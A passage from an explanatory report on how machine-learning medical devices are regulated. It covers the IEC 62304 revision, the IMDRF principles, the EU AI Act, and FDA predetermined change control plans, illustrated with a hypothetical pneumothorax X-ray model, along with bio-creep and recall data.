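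The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was about to issue a second. The IEC forecast publication in October 2028, but the institute considers 2029 more realistic. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in late October, still described the new edition as a draft. Manufacturers therefore have to keep using the 2015 text, probably for at least two more years.

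Even that may be optimistic, because an earlier attempt at a second edition failed. The record for the previous draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), ends with a decision to drop the project. Christian Kaestner, a member of the drafting team, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree.

### What the draft would change

The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would cover all health software, including wellness apps and hospital record systems that are not medical devices. It would also replace the three safety classes with two "process rigour levels". Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The merger of B and C may not last in practice, since the Johner Institute reports that the German committee has discussed letting manufacturers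 restore much of the old distinction in their development plans.

The rule about assuming failure would change too. At present, a manufacturer sets the probability of a software failure at 1 when it chooses the class. Kaestner and Furlong explain in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that the manufacturer would instead assume only that the software contains defects. It could then argue that those defects rarely cause a failure, but if it could not quantify how rarely, it would have to assume the highest probability. Software could qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or could cause only negligible harm. Kaestner warns that the wording may still change.

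This could help some makers of learned models, because they can count their models' errors. It would probably not help the maker of the pneumothorax model, because the invented rate of four serious injuries a year in one hospital is too high to call harm very unlikely. IntuitionLabs also reports that the committee's design specification, a short document that guides the drafting, assigns any software that carries out a risk control to Level II, so even the few lines of code that move an X-ray to the top of the list after two hours would need the more demanding process.

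For learned models, the most important part of the IEC draft is its scope, which explicitly includes health software with machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI. An emergent characteristic is presumably one that nobody programmed directly. The ability to recognise a collapsed lung fits that description, so the draft would cover the code that runs the pneumothorax model but not how well the model performs. The IEC acknowledges that training data have their own lifecycle and allows manufacturers to use other standards for it. Conformity would still depend on inspecting documents and assessing the activities behind them.

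Kaestner says the small role of AI is deliberate, because IEC 62304 is a process standard and relies on other standards for product requirements. This division is reasonable, but Kaestner and Furlong show the standards for AI data management and algorithms as still under development, so manufacturers may have a new lifecycle standard before the standards it depends on.

The draft may also have lost some of its AI content. Kaestner and Furlong's slides show new requirements for planning AI development and an advisory annex. But IntuitionLabs, citing the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that the July 2026 working draft has an AI annex that adds no mandatory requirements. If that is right, a manufacturer could ignore all the AI material and still conform. IntuitionLabs sells consulting and software to medical companies and describes the draft secondhand, so this is weaker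 evidence than the IEC's own statement of scope.

One less prominent change could be quite useful because it might bring training data under configuration management. According to Kaestner, manufacturers would have to control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as source code, a compiler or test tools. For the pneumothorax model, that could include the original X-rays and labels, which would be needed to train it again. But a manufacturer might argue that it can recreate the product by copying the weights file, and Kaestner says manufacturers would choose what to control.

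### Ten principles from regulators

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities that includes the FDA, published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice (N88) in January 2025. Several address weaknesses that IEC 62304 does not address. Test data should be independent of training data, the reference standard should suit its purpose, and the data used for clinical evaluation should represent the intended patients. Manufacturers should also monitor models after release and manage the risks of retraining.

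Under one principle, manufacturers should assess how people and the model perform together, which goes further than a test on stored X-rays. For the pneumothorax model, this could mean giving radiologists a list sorted by the device and measuring how long patients with a collapsed lung wait, and whether the radiologists read unflagged images less carefully. Such a study might find that a model with a sensitivity of 95% leads to more missed cases than one with 90% because radiologists trust the more sensitive model too much, which a target for the model alone could not show.

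The principles are voluntary, and they are too general for an assessor to check the way a tester checks the pump's overdose limit. A manufacturer with X-rays from three university hospitals and one with X-rays from 30 hospitals of all sizes could both call their data representative. The principles still influence other documents. For example, ISO recommends that a risk management team include people who understand good machine learning practice, and refers them to N88.

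### Standards for testing

IEC 63450, one of two IEC drafts about testing, covers AI-enabled medical devices in general. The draft for vote was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September 2026, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A standard that has to apply to both heart monitors and X-ray software can describe how to plan a test and report the results, but it cannot define what counts as a missed pneumothorax.

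IEC 63524 is much narrower. It covers software that analyses lung images, and its title includes the phrase "algorithm performance test methods". A standard for one type of task can settle questions that a general standard has to leave open. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives January 2026 as the end of the comment period on the draft for vote.

Suppose, for example, that CT scans reveal 150 pneumothoraces, of which radiologists can see 100 on the same patients' X-rays. The model flags 92 of those 100 and 8 of the other 50. If the manufacturer counts only the visible cases, the sensitivity is 92%. If it counts every case found on CT, the sensitivity is 100 out of 150, or 67%. Both figures are correct, but if two manufacturers count differently, a hospital comparing their figures could easily buy the worse product. Similar differences arise when one manufacturer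 leaves out blurred images or counts four X-rays of one patient as four cases.

A fixed method would make such results comparable, but judging a product also requires test cases and a threshold it has to reach. Medicine already has standards that provide much of this. To validate an automatic blood pressure monitor under ISO 81060-2, a manufacturer normally tests it on at least 85 people and compares its readings with those of trained observers. The standard also sets rules for the mix of people in the test. The monitor's readings may differ from the observers' by no more than 5 millimetres of mercury on average, with a standard deviation of no more than 8. A monitor that exceeds either limit fails, however good its development records are.

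A committee could write something similar for pneumothorax. It might require testing on at least 300 CT-confirmed cases without a chest drain, collected at hospitals that supplied no training data, and set a minimum sensitivity for large pneumothoraces. Once one team had discovered the drain problem, every manufacturer would have to test for it, including those that had never heard of it. This may be the greatest advantage of a standard for a single task.

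Such a standard would still provide a statistical target, not a complete rule, and it would become outdated. If doctors began to use a new implant that hid the air beside it, the standard would not cover the implant until a committee revised it, which could take years, as the long wait for IEC 62304 suggests. Publishing a fixed set of test images would be faster but would tempt manufacturers to tune their models to those images. Publishing only the method and the minimum numbers would avoid this, but manufacturers could then choose easy cases.

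### European law

The EU's AI Act is the only document in the table with the force of law. It treats a medical device with a learned model as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The pneumothorax model would need that assessment under the current device rules, so its manufacturer would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the software to log its operation and allow human oversight. The training and test data would have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The instructions for use would have to state the model's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it.

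These duties overlap with those in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests (IVDR). The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together experts from national authorities, explains in its guidance MDCG 2025-6 that the device regulations address the risks of software but not explicitly those specific to AI, so manufacturers have to comply with both sets of duties (MDCG, 2025). The group also warns that a "deployer" under the AI Act is not the same as a "user" under the device regulations. For the pneumothorax model, the deployer would usually be the hospital and the user would be the radiologist.

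The duty on data is the largest addition, because it would make the manufacturer's choice of X-rays a legal question. A manufacturer that used the program-extracted labels in some public X-ray collections would have to justify them, since it could have reduced the errors by having radiologists read a sample of the images. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no limit on how many collapsed lungs a model may miss.

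None of these duties apply to the pneumothorax model yet. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. The results of the negotiations include a later timetable and the removal of double regulation, according to Wery's *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval later that month.

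A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could have a much greater effect. It would reform the device regulations and move them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission would instead have to take those duties into account when it adopted further rules under the device regulations. Until it did, the pneumothorax model's manufacturer would have no specific legal duty to show that its X-rays were representative, although the general safety and performance requirements would still apply.

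The reform was not yet law in autumn 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. In September, as EU health ministers met to discuss it, Germany's TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against quietly taking medical devices out of the AI Act through the device reform. TÜV companies earn money from testing and certification, so the association has an interest in keeping the Act's duties. Others want less overlap. Experts at a Barcelona conference called for a more streamlined framework for AI in health care, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

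### From judging the process to judging the product

On one view, all these documents apply the old approach to data. Manufacturers would plan how to collect X-rays, record who labelled them and justify their choices, and assessors would read the records, as they do for code. ISO/TS 24971-2, the IMDRF principles and most of the AI Act fit this description. Following them is still useful, because the records contain information that a reviewer cannot recover from the model's weights.

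Good data records are still weaker evidence than good code records. Once a reviewer has checked that the pump's code matches its requirement, few things can still go wrong with the overdose limit. But the X-ray model may have learned to look for drains even if a reviewer has checked that the images came from 30 hospitals and that three radiologists labelled each one. Only a test on patients without drains would show this.

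The other view is that test standards for single tasks mark a change of approach because they begin to assess the product. IEC 63524 does this in principle, but if it specifies only how to measure performance, manufacturers will still decide what performance is good enough. It also covers only one family of products, while AI-enabled devices perform a wide range of tasks. Committees could probably write standards for a few dozen common tasks, such as finding a pneumothorax or a stroke, where many manufacturers sell similar products and a workable reference standard exists. For rarer tasks, the effort would be hard to justify.

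A regulator can also settle test methods and thresholds for one device at a time. The FDA already does this for some changes to learned models when it authorises a manufacturer's plan for future versions.

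## What does an approved plan for future model changes solve?

The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA authorises a device as it is at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. This arrangement suits learned models poorly. Once the pneumothorax model is in use, its manufacturer can collect new X-rays, identify which patients it misses and retrain it. But retraining can change any of the model's outputs, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission.

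The median review time for learned devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 was 151 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). A manufacturer that retrained twice a year would have a submission under review for about 300 days out of 365. Hospitals would use the older version during that time, even if the newer one found more untreated patients.

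A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review planned changes to a model in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass. The FDA authorises this plan together with the device, and a later version that passes the tests can go to hospitals without another FDA review.

### From proposal to law

The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress put it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

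The FDA then gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), published that December after a draft in April 2023. The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. The reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to a newsletter from The FDA Group, a private company. The 2024 text had cited that administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The practical advice seems unchanged. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a legal summary of the reissued text, describes the same three-part plan and the same six example devices.

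The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends limiting them to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. These changes may improve measured performance through retraining, extend the device to new inputs such as another make of X-ray machine, or adapt it to a particular group of the patients it already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

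The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in the data.
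- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, and test the whole device again.
- Update procedures cover how hospitals will receive the new version, what the manufacturer will tell them, how it will monitor the device and, where applicable, when it will go back to an earlier version.

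If a version fails its evaluation, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not release that version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) identifies an exception that was added to the draft. Only an "unresolvable" failure blocks the change, and the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong images, but it would be a serious loophole if manufacturers could explain away any bad result, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A version with a 5% chance of passing a test it should fail has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

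The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the device with each change to the device without any changes, describes the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the planned tests keep the device safe. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For example, the manufacturer of the pneumothorax model might plan to improve results for patients without a chest drain and also to add images from portable machines. Portable images often come from very ill patients, many of whom may have drains, so training on them could strengthen the model's reliance on drains, which the first change was meant to reduce.

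The FDA also recommends a table that links each planned change to the methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating and updating the model. This restores some of the traceability that learned models lack, because an assessor can trace a planned change to its test, though not to particular weights in the model.

### Changes that need a new submission

A plan can't take a device outside its intended use, and should generally keep the device within its indications for use, which describe the condition and patients in more detail. The final guidance is slightly more flexible on indications than the draft, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). For instance, a manufacturer may be able to plan for use with an additional device.

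One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the pneumothorax model. The software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's list. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to raise sensitivity and to extend it to new X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to detect pneumothorax too, with the same sensitivity and specificity as for feeding tubes. This change needs a new submission because it was not in the plan. The equal percentages would not show that the two uses are equally safe anyway, because missing a pneumothorax and missing a misplaced feeding tube lead to different harms.

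The limits in the other examples are similar. The maker of a skin lesion tool may make it work with more smartphones if their cameras meet a stated minimum, but may not add a heat-sensing camera or offer the tool directly to patients. The maker of a patient monitor may retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the retrained model turns out to predict a patient's decline, the maker needs a new submission before advertising that ability.

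An approved plan also stops covering a change if the manufacturer cannot follow the agreed method. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the plan no longer covered the update. The same would apply if the pneumothorax model's manufacturer had agreed to use three radiologists' readings and later wanted to use CT. This seemingly strict rule also stops a manufacturer from switching to an easier standard, such as counting only cases visible on the X-ray.

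### A short plan for the pneumothorax model

In the plan below, the authorised version has a sensitivity of 90% overall and 81% in patients without a drain. All the figures are invented, and a real plan would be far more detailed.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model to find more pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain, at most twice a year, with the same version for all hospitals |
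| Data | New X-rays from at least ten hospitals, with CT as the reference standard for the test data; test images from five other hospitals, held by a separate team |
| Retraining | Begins when 20,000 new labelled X-rays are available; may change the weights but not the type of network or the threshold |
| Evaluation | At least 1,000 new pneumothorax cases, 400 of them without a drain, and 5,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax |
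| Acceptance criteria | Higher sensitivity without a drain than the last version; overall sensitivity and specificity less than two points below both the original and the last version |
| Update | Hospitals receive the new results for each group before installation; the manufacturer can restore the previous version within a day |
| Impact assessment | Main benefit: earlier reading for untreated patients. Main risks: more false alarms, and new misses in patients the old version would have flagged |

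The manufacturer would have to show that the differences are larger than chance could explain, so a new version that scored slightly higher on 400 cases would not necessarily pass.

Manufacturers have begun to use such plans. Fibresolve is software for the non-invasive diagnosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised its plan as part of the original De Novo decision, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under it. Like the 2019 proposal, the plan has one document on what may change and another on how to change it. The updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that results for subgroups were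 not appreciably worse than the previous version's.

Fixed overall targets are a sensible safeguard because they stay the same across updates, but they don't protect performance above the target. If the pneumothorax model had a sensitivity target of 80% and an actual sensitivity of 90%, a later version could lose nearly ten points and still meet the target. Comparing each version with the previous one would catch a sudden drop of that size but might miss several smaller ones.

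### Tests in place of a specification

An authorised plan sets the tests that the next version must pass, and the FDA agrees to them before that version exists. The tests stand in for a specification of what the version should output for a particular X-ray, which the plan does not provide. This is an improvement on IEC 62304, under which the manufacturer alone chooses any performance figures, but the quality of the tests limits the plan's value.

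Suppose hospitals are using version A from the earlier risk analysis. A plan whose only criterion was overall sensitivity would let the manufacturer replace version A with version B, which is more sensitive overall but would lead to more serious injuries.

The plan in the table would block version B because that version finds fewer of the cases without a drain. The plan would also block version C, even though it is the safest of the three. Version C's overall sensitivity is two points below version A's, so the manufacturer could not show a loss of less than two points. Most of the new misses would be in patients who already have a drain. The manufacturer could have allowed a wider margin for these patients, but it would have had to think of that before submitting the plan.

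The same difficulty arises with hazards discovered after the FDA has authorised the plan, such as the new implant in the earlier example. The manufacturer can still run an extra test and hold back a version that fails, because it never has to make a planned change. But adding the test to the plan would normally require a new submission, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

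The criteria in the table are also averages, so a retrained model could meet all of them and still miss some patients whom the old version would have flagged, like the 20 in the earlier retraining example. A better plan would require a radiologist to look at each of those patients' images before release and check whether they had something in common, which would take perhaps an hour for 20 images.

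### How small losses add up

Suppose a plan compares each update only with the version it replaces, and allows a loss of up to two percentage points of sensitivity. The first update can take the model from 90% to 88%, the second to 86%, and the fifth to 80%. Each update passes, but the model now misses twice as many patients. In the hospital from the earlier risk analysis, the expected number of serious injuries a year among missed patients rises from four to eight. If each version must also stay within two points of the original, sensitivity can't fall below 88%, which keeps the expected number of injuries to about five.

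Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from trials designed to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next, the standard falls. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether the same could happen to learned models under the FDA's 2019 proposal. They argued that the risk is greater for software because a company can propose new versions far more easily than new drugs. They also noted that companies sometimes profit from changes that don't benefit patients, for example because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

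Under one framework, an update is acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves. A series of acceptable updates can still make a model worse on every measure. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the model starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The first update raises sensitivity by half a point and lowers specificity by two points. The second raises specificity by half a point and lowers sensitivity by two points. Both updates are acceptable, but they leave both measures at 88.5%. If updates keep alternating this way, both measures are at 82.5% after ten updates.

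Feng and colleagues considered two simple policies. "Reset" requires a new version to be acceptable compared with the current one, while "Baseline" requires it to be acceptable compared with the original. The table shows what these and two other rules would allow with a margin of two points, if the first update raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% and every later update lost as much as the rule permitted.

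| New version compared with | Lowest sensitivity after one more update | After five more updates |
|---|---|---|
| The current version ("Reset") | 93% | 85% |
| The original ("Baseline") | 88% | 88% |
| Both, as the FDA recommends | 93% | 88% |
| The best version so far | 93% | 93% |

The FDA's rule prevents a sudden loss and an unlimited decline, but it still lets patients gradually lose the benefit of an earlier improvement. Comparing each new version with the best one so far would prevent this. However, the best test result may be partly due to luck, and the manufacturer would then have to match a figure that no version had really reached.

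Larger tests do not stop small losses from adding up across updates. Suppose two versions disagree on 5% of pneumothorax cases. With about 1,000 cases, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one has an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below two percentage points. With 5,000 cases, a version that is truly one point worse has an 88% chance of passing the same test. More data make it easier for a slightly worse version to pass, and the manufacturer can then introduce another small loss at the next update.

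Chance errors add to the decline when a manufacturer proposes many versions. If each of 20 unacceptable versions has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control for such errors.

They therefore designed two policies that limit errors over the whole series of updates. One controls the expected number of bad approvals, and the other controls the proportion of approvals that are bad, along with a similar ratio for the benchmarks used in later comparisons. Both policies use alpha-investing, which gives the manufacturer a limited allowance for statistical error. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and a successful test restores some. In the simulations, both policies controlled bio-creep and approved almost as many useful updates.

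These results are a good argument for controlling errors across the whole plan, but they are weak evidence of how often real devices get worse. Feng and colleagues assumed the patients and the source of the data stay the same, but hospitals buy new machines and treat different patients. They also let manufacturers propose any change, including harmful ones, whereas most manufacturers presumably try to improve their models.

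A new submission could also let performance decline further. When a manufacturer applies to make a change outside its plan, the FDA wants to know how the device now performs but does not intend to review earlier changes under the plan again. If a version with 88% sensitivity then became the baseline for a new plan, the next updates could lower sensitivity to 86%. Congress partly guarded against this for competing products. A competitor that bases its 510(k) on the device must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version in a later submission.

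Comparisons within a plan matter more because incident reports are unlikely to reveal a slow decline in performance. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring learned devices, manufacturers do not have to report gradual loss of performance to the FDA.

### Using the same test images again

All these comparisons depend on test images that have not influenced the model. A manufacturer making many updates under a plan may be tempted to reuse the same images each time, which could make the results misleading.

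Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions on the same 1,000 pneumothorax cases, and any two versions disagree on 5% of the cases. The best one will score about 0.9 points above the average by chance alone. If the team has tried 100 versions by the fifth update, the best will score about 1.3 points above the average. A plan that allowed a measured loss of two points could then let through a version that was really about three points worse. Deliberate tuning to the test images, which this calculation ignores, could make the error much larger.

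The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but does not prescribe a method. The most reliable method is to collect new images for each update. If 2% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 1,000 new cases requires about 50,000 X-rays, which is how many a hospital the size of the one in the earlier example takes in a year. Ten such hospitals could supply them in just over five weeks. The manufacturer would still have to establish the right diagnosis for each image, and collection would take longer if the test were restricted to patients who also had a CT scan.

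A cheaper method is to let a separate organisation keep the images and tell the developers only whether a version passed, so that they learn much less from each attempt than they would from a list of errors. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, and researchers have proposed limiting how much each result reveals about individual test cases, an approach known as differential privacy. Feng and colleagues point out that this cannot help if a new version needs information that nobody collected before. For instance, an old set of X-rays could not test a version that also used the patient's blood oxygen if the records did not include it.

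Their own policies rely only on data collected after a device goes on sale. These data avoid the reuse problem but may create another, because the device can affect the diagnoses used to judge it. Feng and colleagues raise this difficulty for a blood test for cancer. With the pneumothorax model, radiologists might look more carefully at flagged images and find more of the faint cases there. Faint cases in unflagged images would stay undiagnosed and would not count as misses, so the model would look more sensitive than it was. CT scans, or a second reading by radiologists who could not see the flags, would reduce this bias.

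### How many devices have a plan?

Few manufacturers use the new route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment; 72% had all four. Among plans that described how users would learn about a change, 70% relied on the labelling or instructions for use, which a radiologist may not read again after every update.

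Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had plans, including 15 in radiology. A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 reported for 2024. The studies must therefore have counted plans or devices differently. Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain the difference, since the agency's public database and the individual device summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 devices. By any of these counts, most new devices have no plan, although the number of radiology devices with plans rose after the final guidance.

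The preprint also scored how fully the public summaries described each plan, on a scale from 0 to 8. Scores covered the whole range and averaged 5. None of the summaries included continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may contain these details, because manufacturers can omit trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the summaries. But a hospital cannot tell from the public record how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer acted.

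A petition asked the FDA to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which mark possible signs of disease on medical images, from 510(k) review. The law permits such exemptions for class II devices. The FDA refused, and the preprint interprets the refusal as confirmation that the agency prefers to manage later changes through PCCPs. An exemption would have removed much of the need for plans and spared manufacturers the delays, but they could then have sold a retrained model without FDA review of its acceptance criteria. Their quality system duties would have remained, but those duties do not set a required level of performance.

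### Why do so few manufacturers use one?

Some manufacturers may gain little from a plan. If a company retrains its model every three years, an ordinary review of about five months may be less trouble than predicting in a plan what the model will need. Manufacturers also prepare the plan before the device has been widely used, when they don't yet know which patients it tends to miss. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the manufacturer cannot resolve, it may authorise the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

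Baumhardt notes that the rules also bar a manufacturer from establishing its first plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for certain changes to its own device. Of the 168 learned devices counted for 2024, 20 (12%) used that procedure, so at least those 20 could not have received a first plan with that clearance.

Testing is the obstacle for models that update themselves during use. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but it expects manufacturers to verify and validate the entire device after each one. King & Spalding calls this a significant barrier to continuous learning and warns that companies might not recover the cost of developing such a product if they could not reach agreement with the FDA. The firm advises manufacturers, so it has reason to stress their difficulties. The requirement seems justified for the pneumothorax model, because a version that changed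 every night could start missing untreated patients before anyone had tested it.

Uncertainty may also keep manufacturers from obtaining plans. The study of 2024 devices suggests that they do not yet know how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. Both studies relied on FDA records, which show who obtained a plan but not why others did not. Interviews with manufacturers that considered a plan and decided against it would be more informative.

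## Do learned medical devices made under these rules prove safe in use?

Standards, tests and change plans are all meant to protect patients, so the best check on them would be the safety record of devices already in hospitals. Manufacturers have recalled few learned devices, and researchers have found only dozens of reported injuries, but the record is so incomplete that it supports only weak conclusions about whether the devices are safe.

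### How many devices are there?

The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 figure of about 1,450 authorised devices is out of date. The FDA updated its list on 4 September, according to its device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counts 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 are in radiology and 1,553 came through the 510(k) route.

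Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. They treated an updated version with its own authorisation as a new entry, so the total is not the number of separate products. The FDA has also said that its list is not exhaustive. More importantly, counts of authorisations don't measure how many hospitals use a device or on how many patients. Without knowing how many patients the devices are used on, nobody can calculate how often they harm people.

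### What manufacturers disclose about their tests

The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises. Researchers who read the summaries of 691 learned devices cleared up to July 2023 found that 46.7% did not report the study design and 53.3% did not report the training sample size. Only 24% gave a sensitivity, so a hospital often could not find out how many cases a device misses. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had results for patients, such as survival.

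*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not say for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, 12 were randomised, and 259 had no stated design. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. Hospitals record both routinely, so results for groups that need extra labelling, such as patients with and without a chest drain, are probably rarer still.

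Evidence that devices help patients is rarer than evidence that they are accurate. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

A device with an almost empty public summary may still have gone through good tests, because the FDA leaves most of what manufacturers submit out of its public documents, according to Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* also quotes the agency as saying that its reviewers consider whether each study was suitably diverse. The 218 devices with no clinical study are harder to explain by these omissions, though some of them may do jobs, such as sharpening an image,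 for which tests on stored images could be enough.

### Recalls

In a recall, the manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it, often with a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. The last column below shows their results, beside those of the two studies of public summaries.

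| | 691 devices | 903 devices | 950 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised up to | July 2023 | August 2024 | 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) | 60 (6.3%) |
| Recalls | 113 | Not reported | 182 |

The studies overlap heavily, so they do not independently confirm one another. The difference between 43 and 60 recalled devices is too large for 47 extra devices and a few months to explain, so the teams must have matched recalls to devices differently. Lee and colleagues counted a recall notice more than once if it covered several devices.

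Of their 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of this is an artefact, because many of the devices were new and a device cleared in 2024 can only have had an early recall. But the team also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls over time, using a method that allows for their different ages. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in their first year, against about 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that. The early concentration seems real, which suggests that use in hospitals reveals problems that the tests before sale did not.

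Devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for specialty, year of clearance and type of manufacturer. Companies listed on the stock market had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early.

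Hardware could explain at least some of this, because large listed companies make many of the scanners and other machines that contain a learned model, and machines have more parts that can fail. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to the 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were purely software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

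In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, three times the 2.6% among devices with one. The link was much weaker in their statistical model, where a typical radiology machine with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it lacked a study and 3.7% if it had one. The 95% intervals were 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, so the data are compatible with no difference. It would still be surprising if clinical testing made no difference, but recalls are a poor way to measure its effect.

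### Why wrong outputs seldom reach the record

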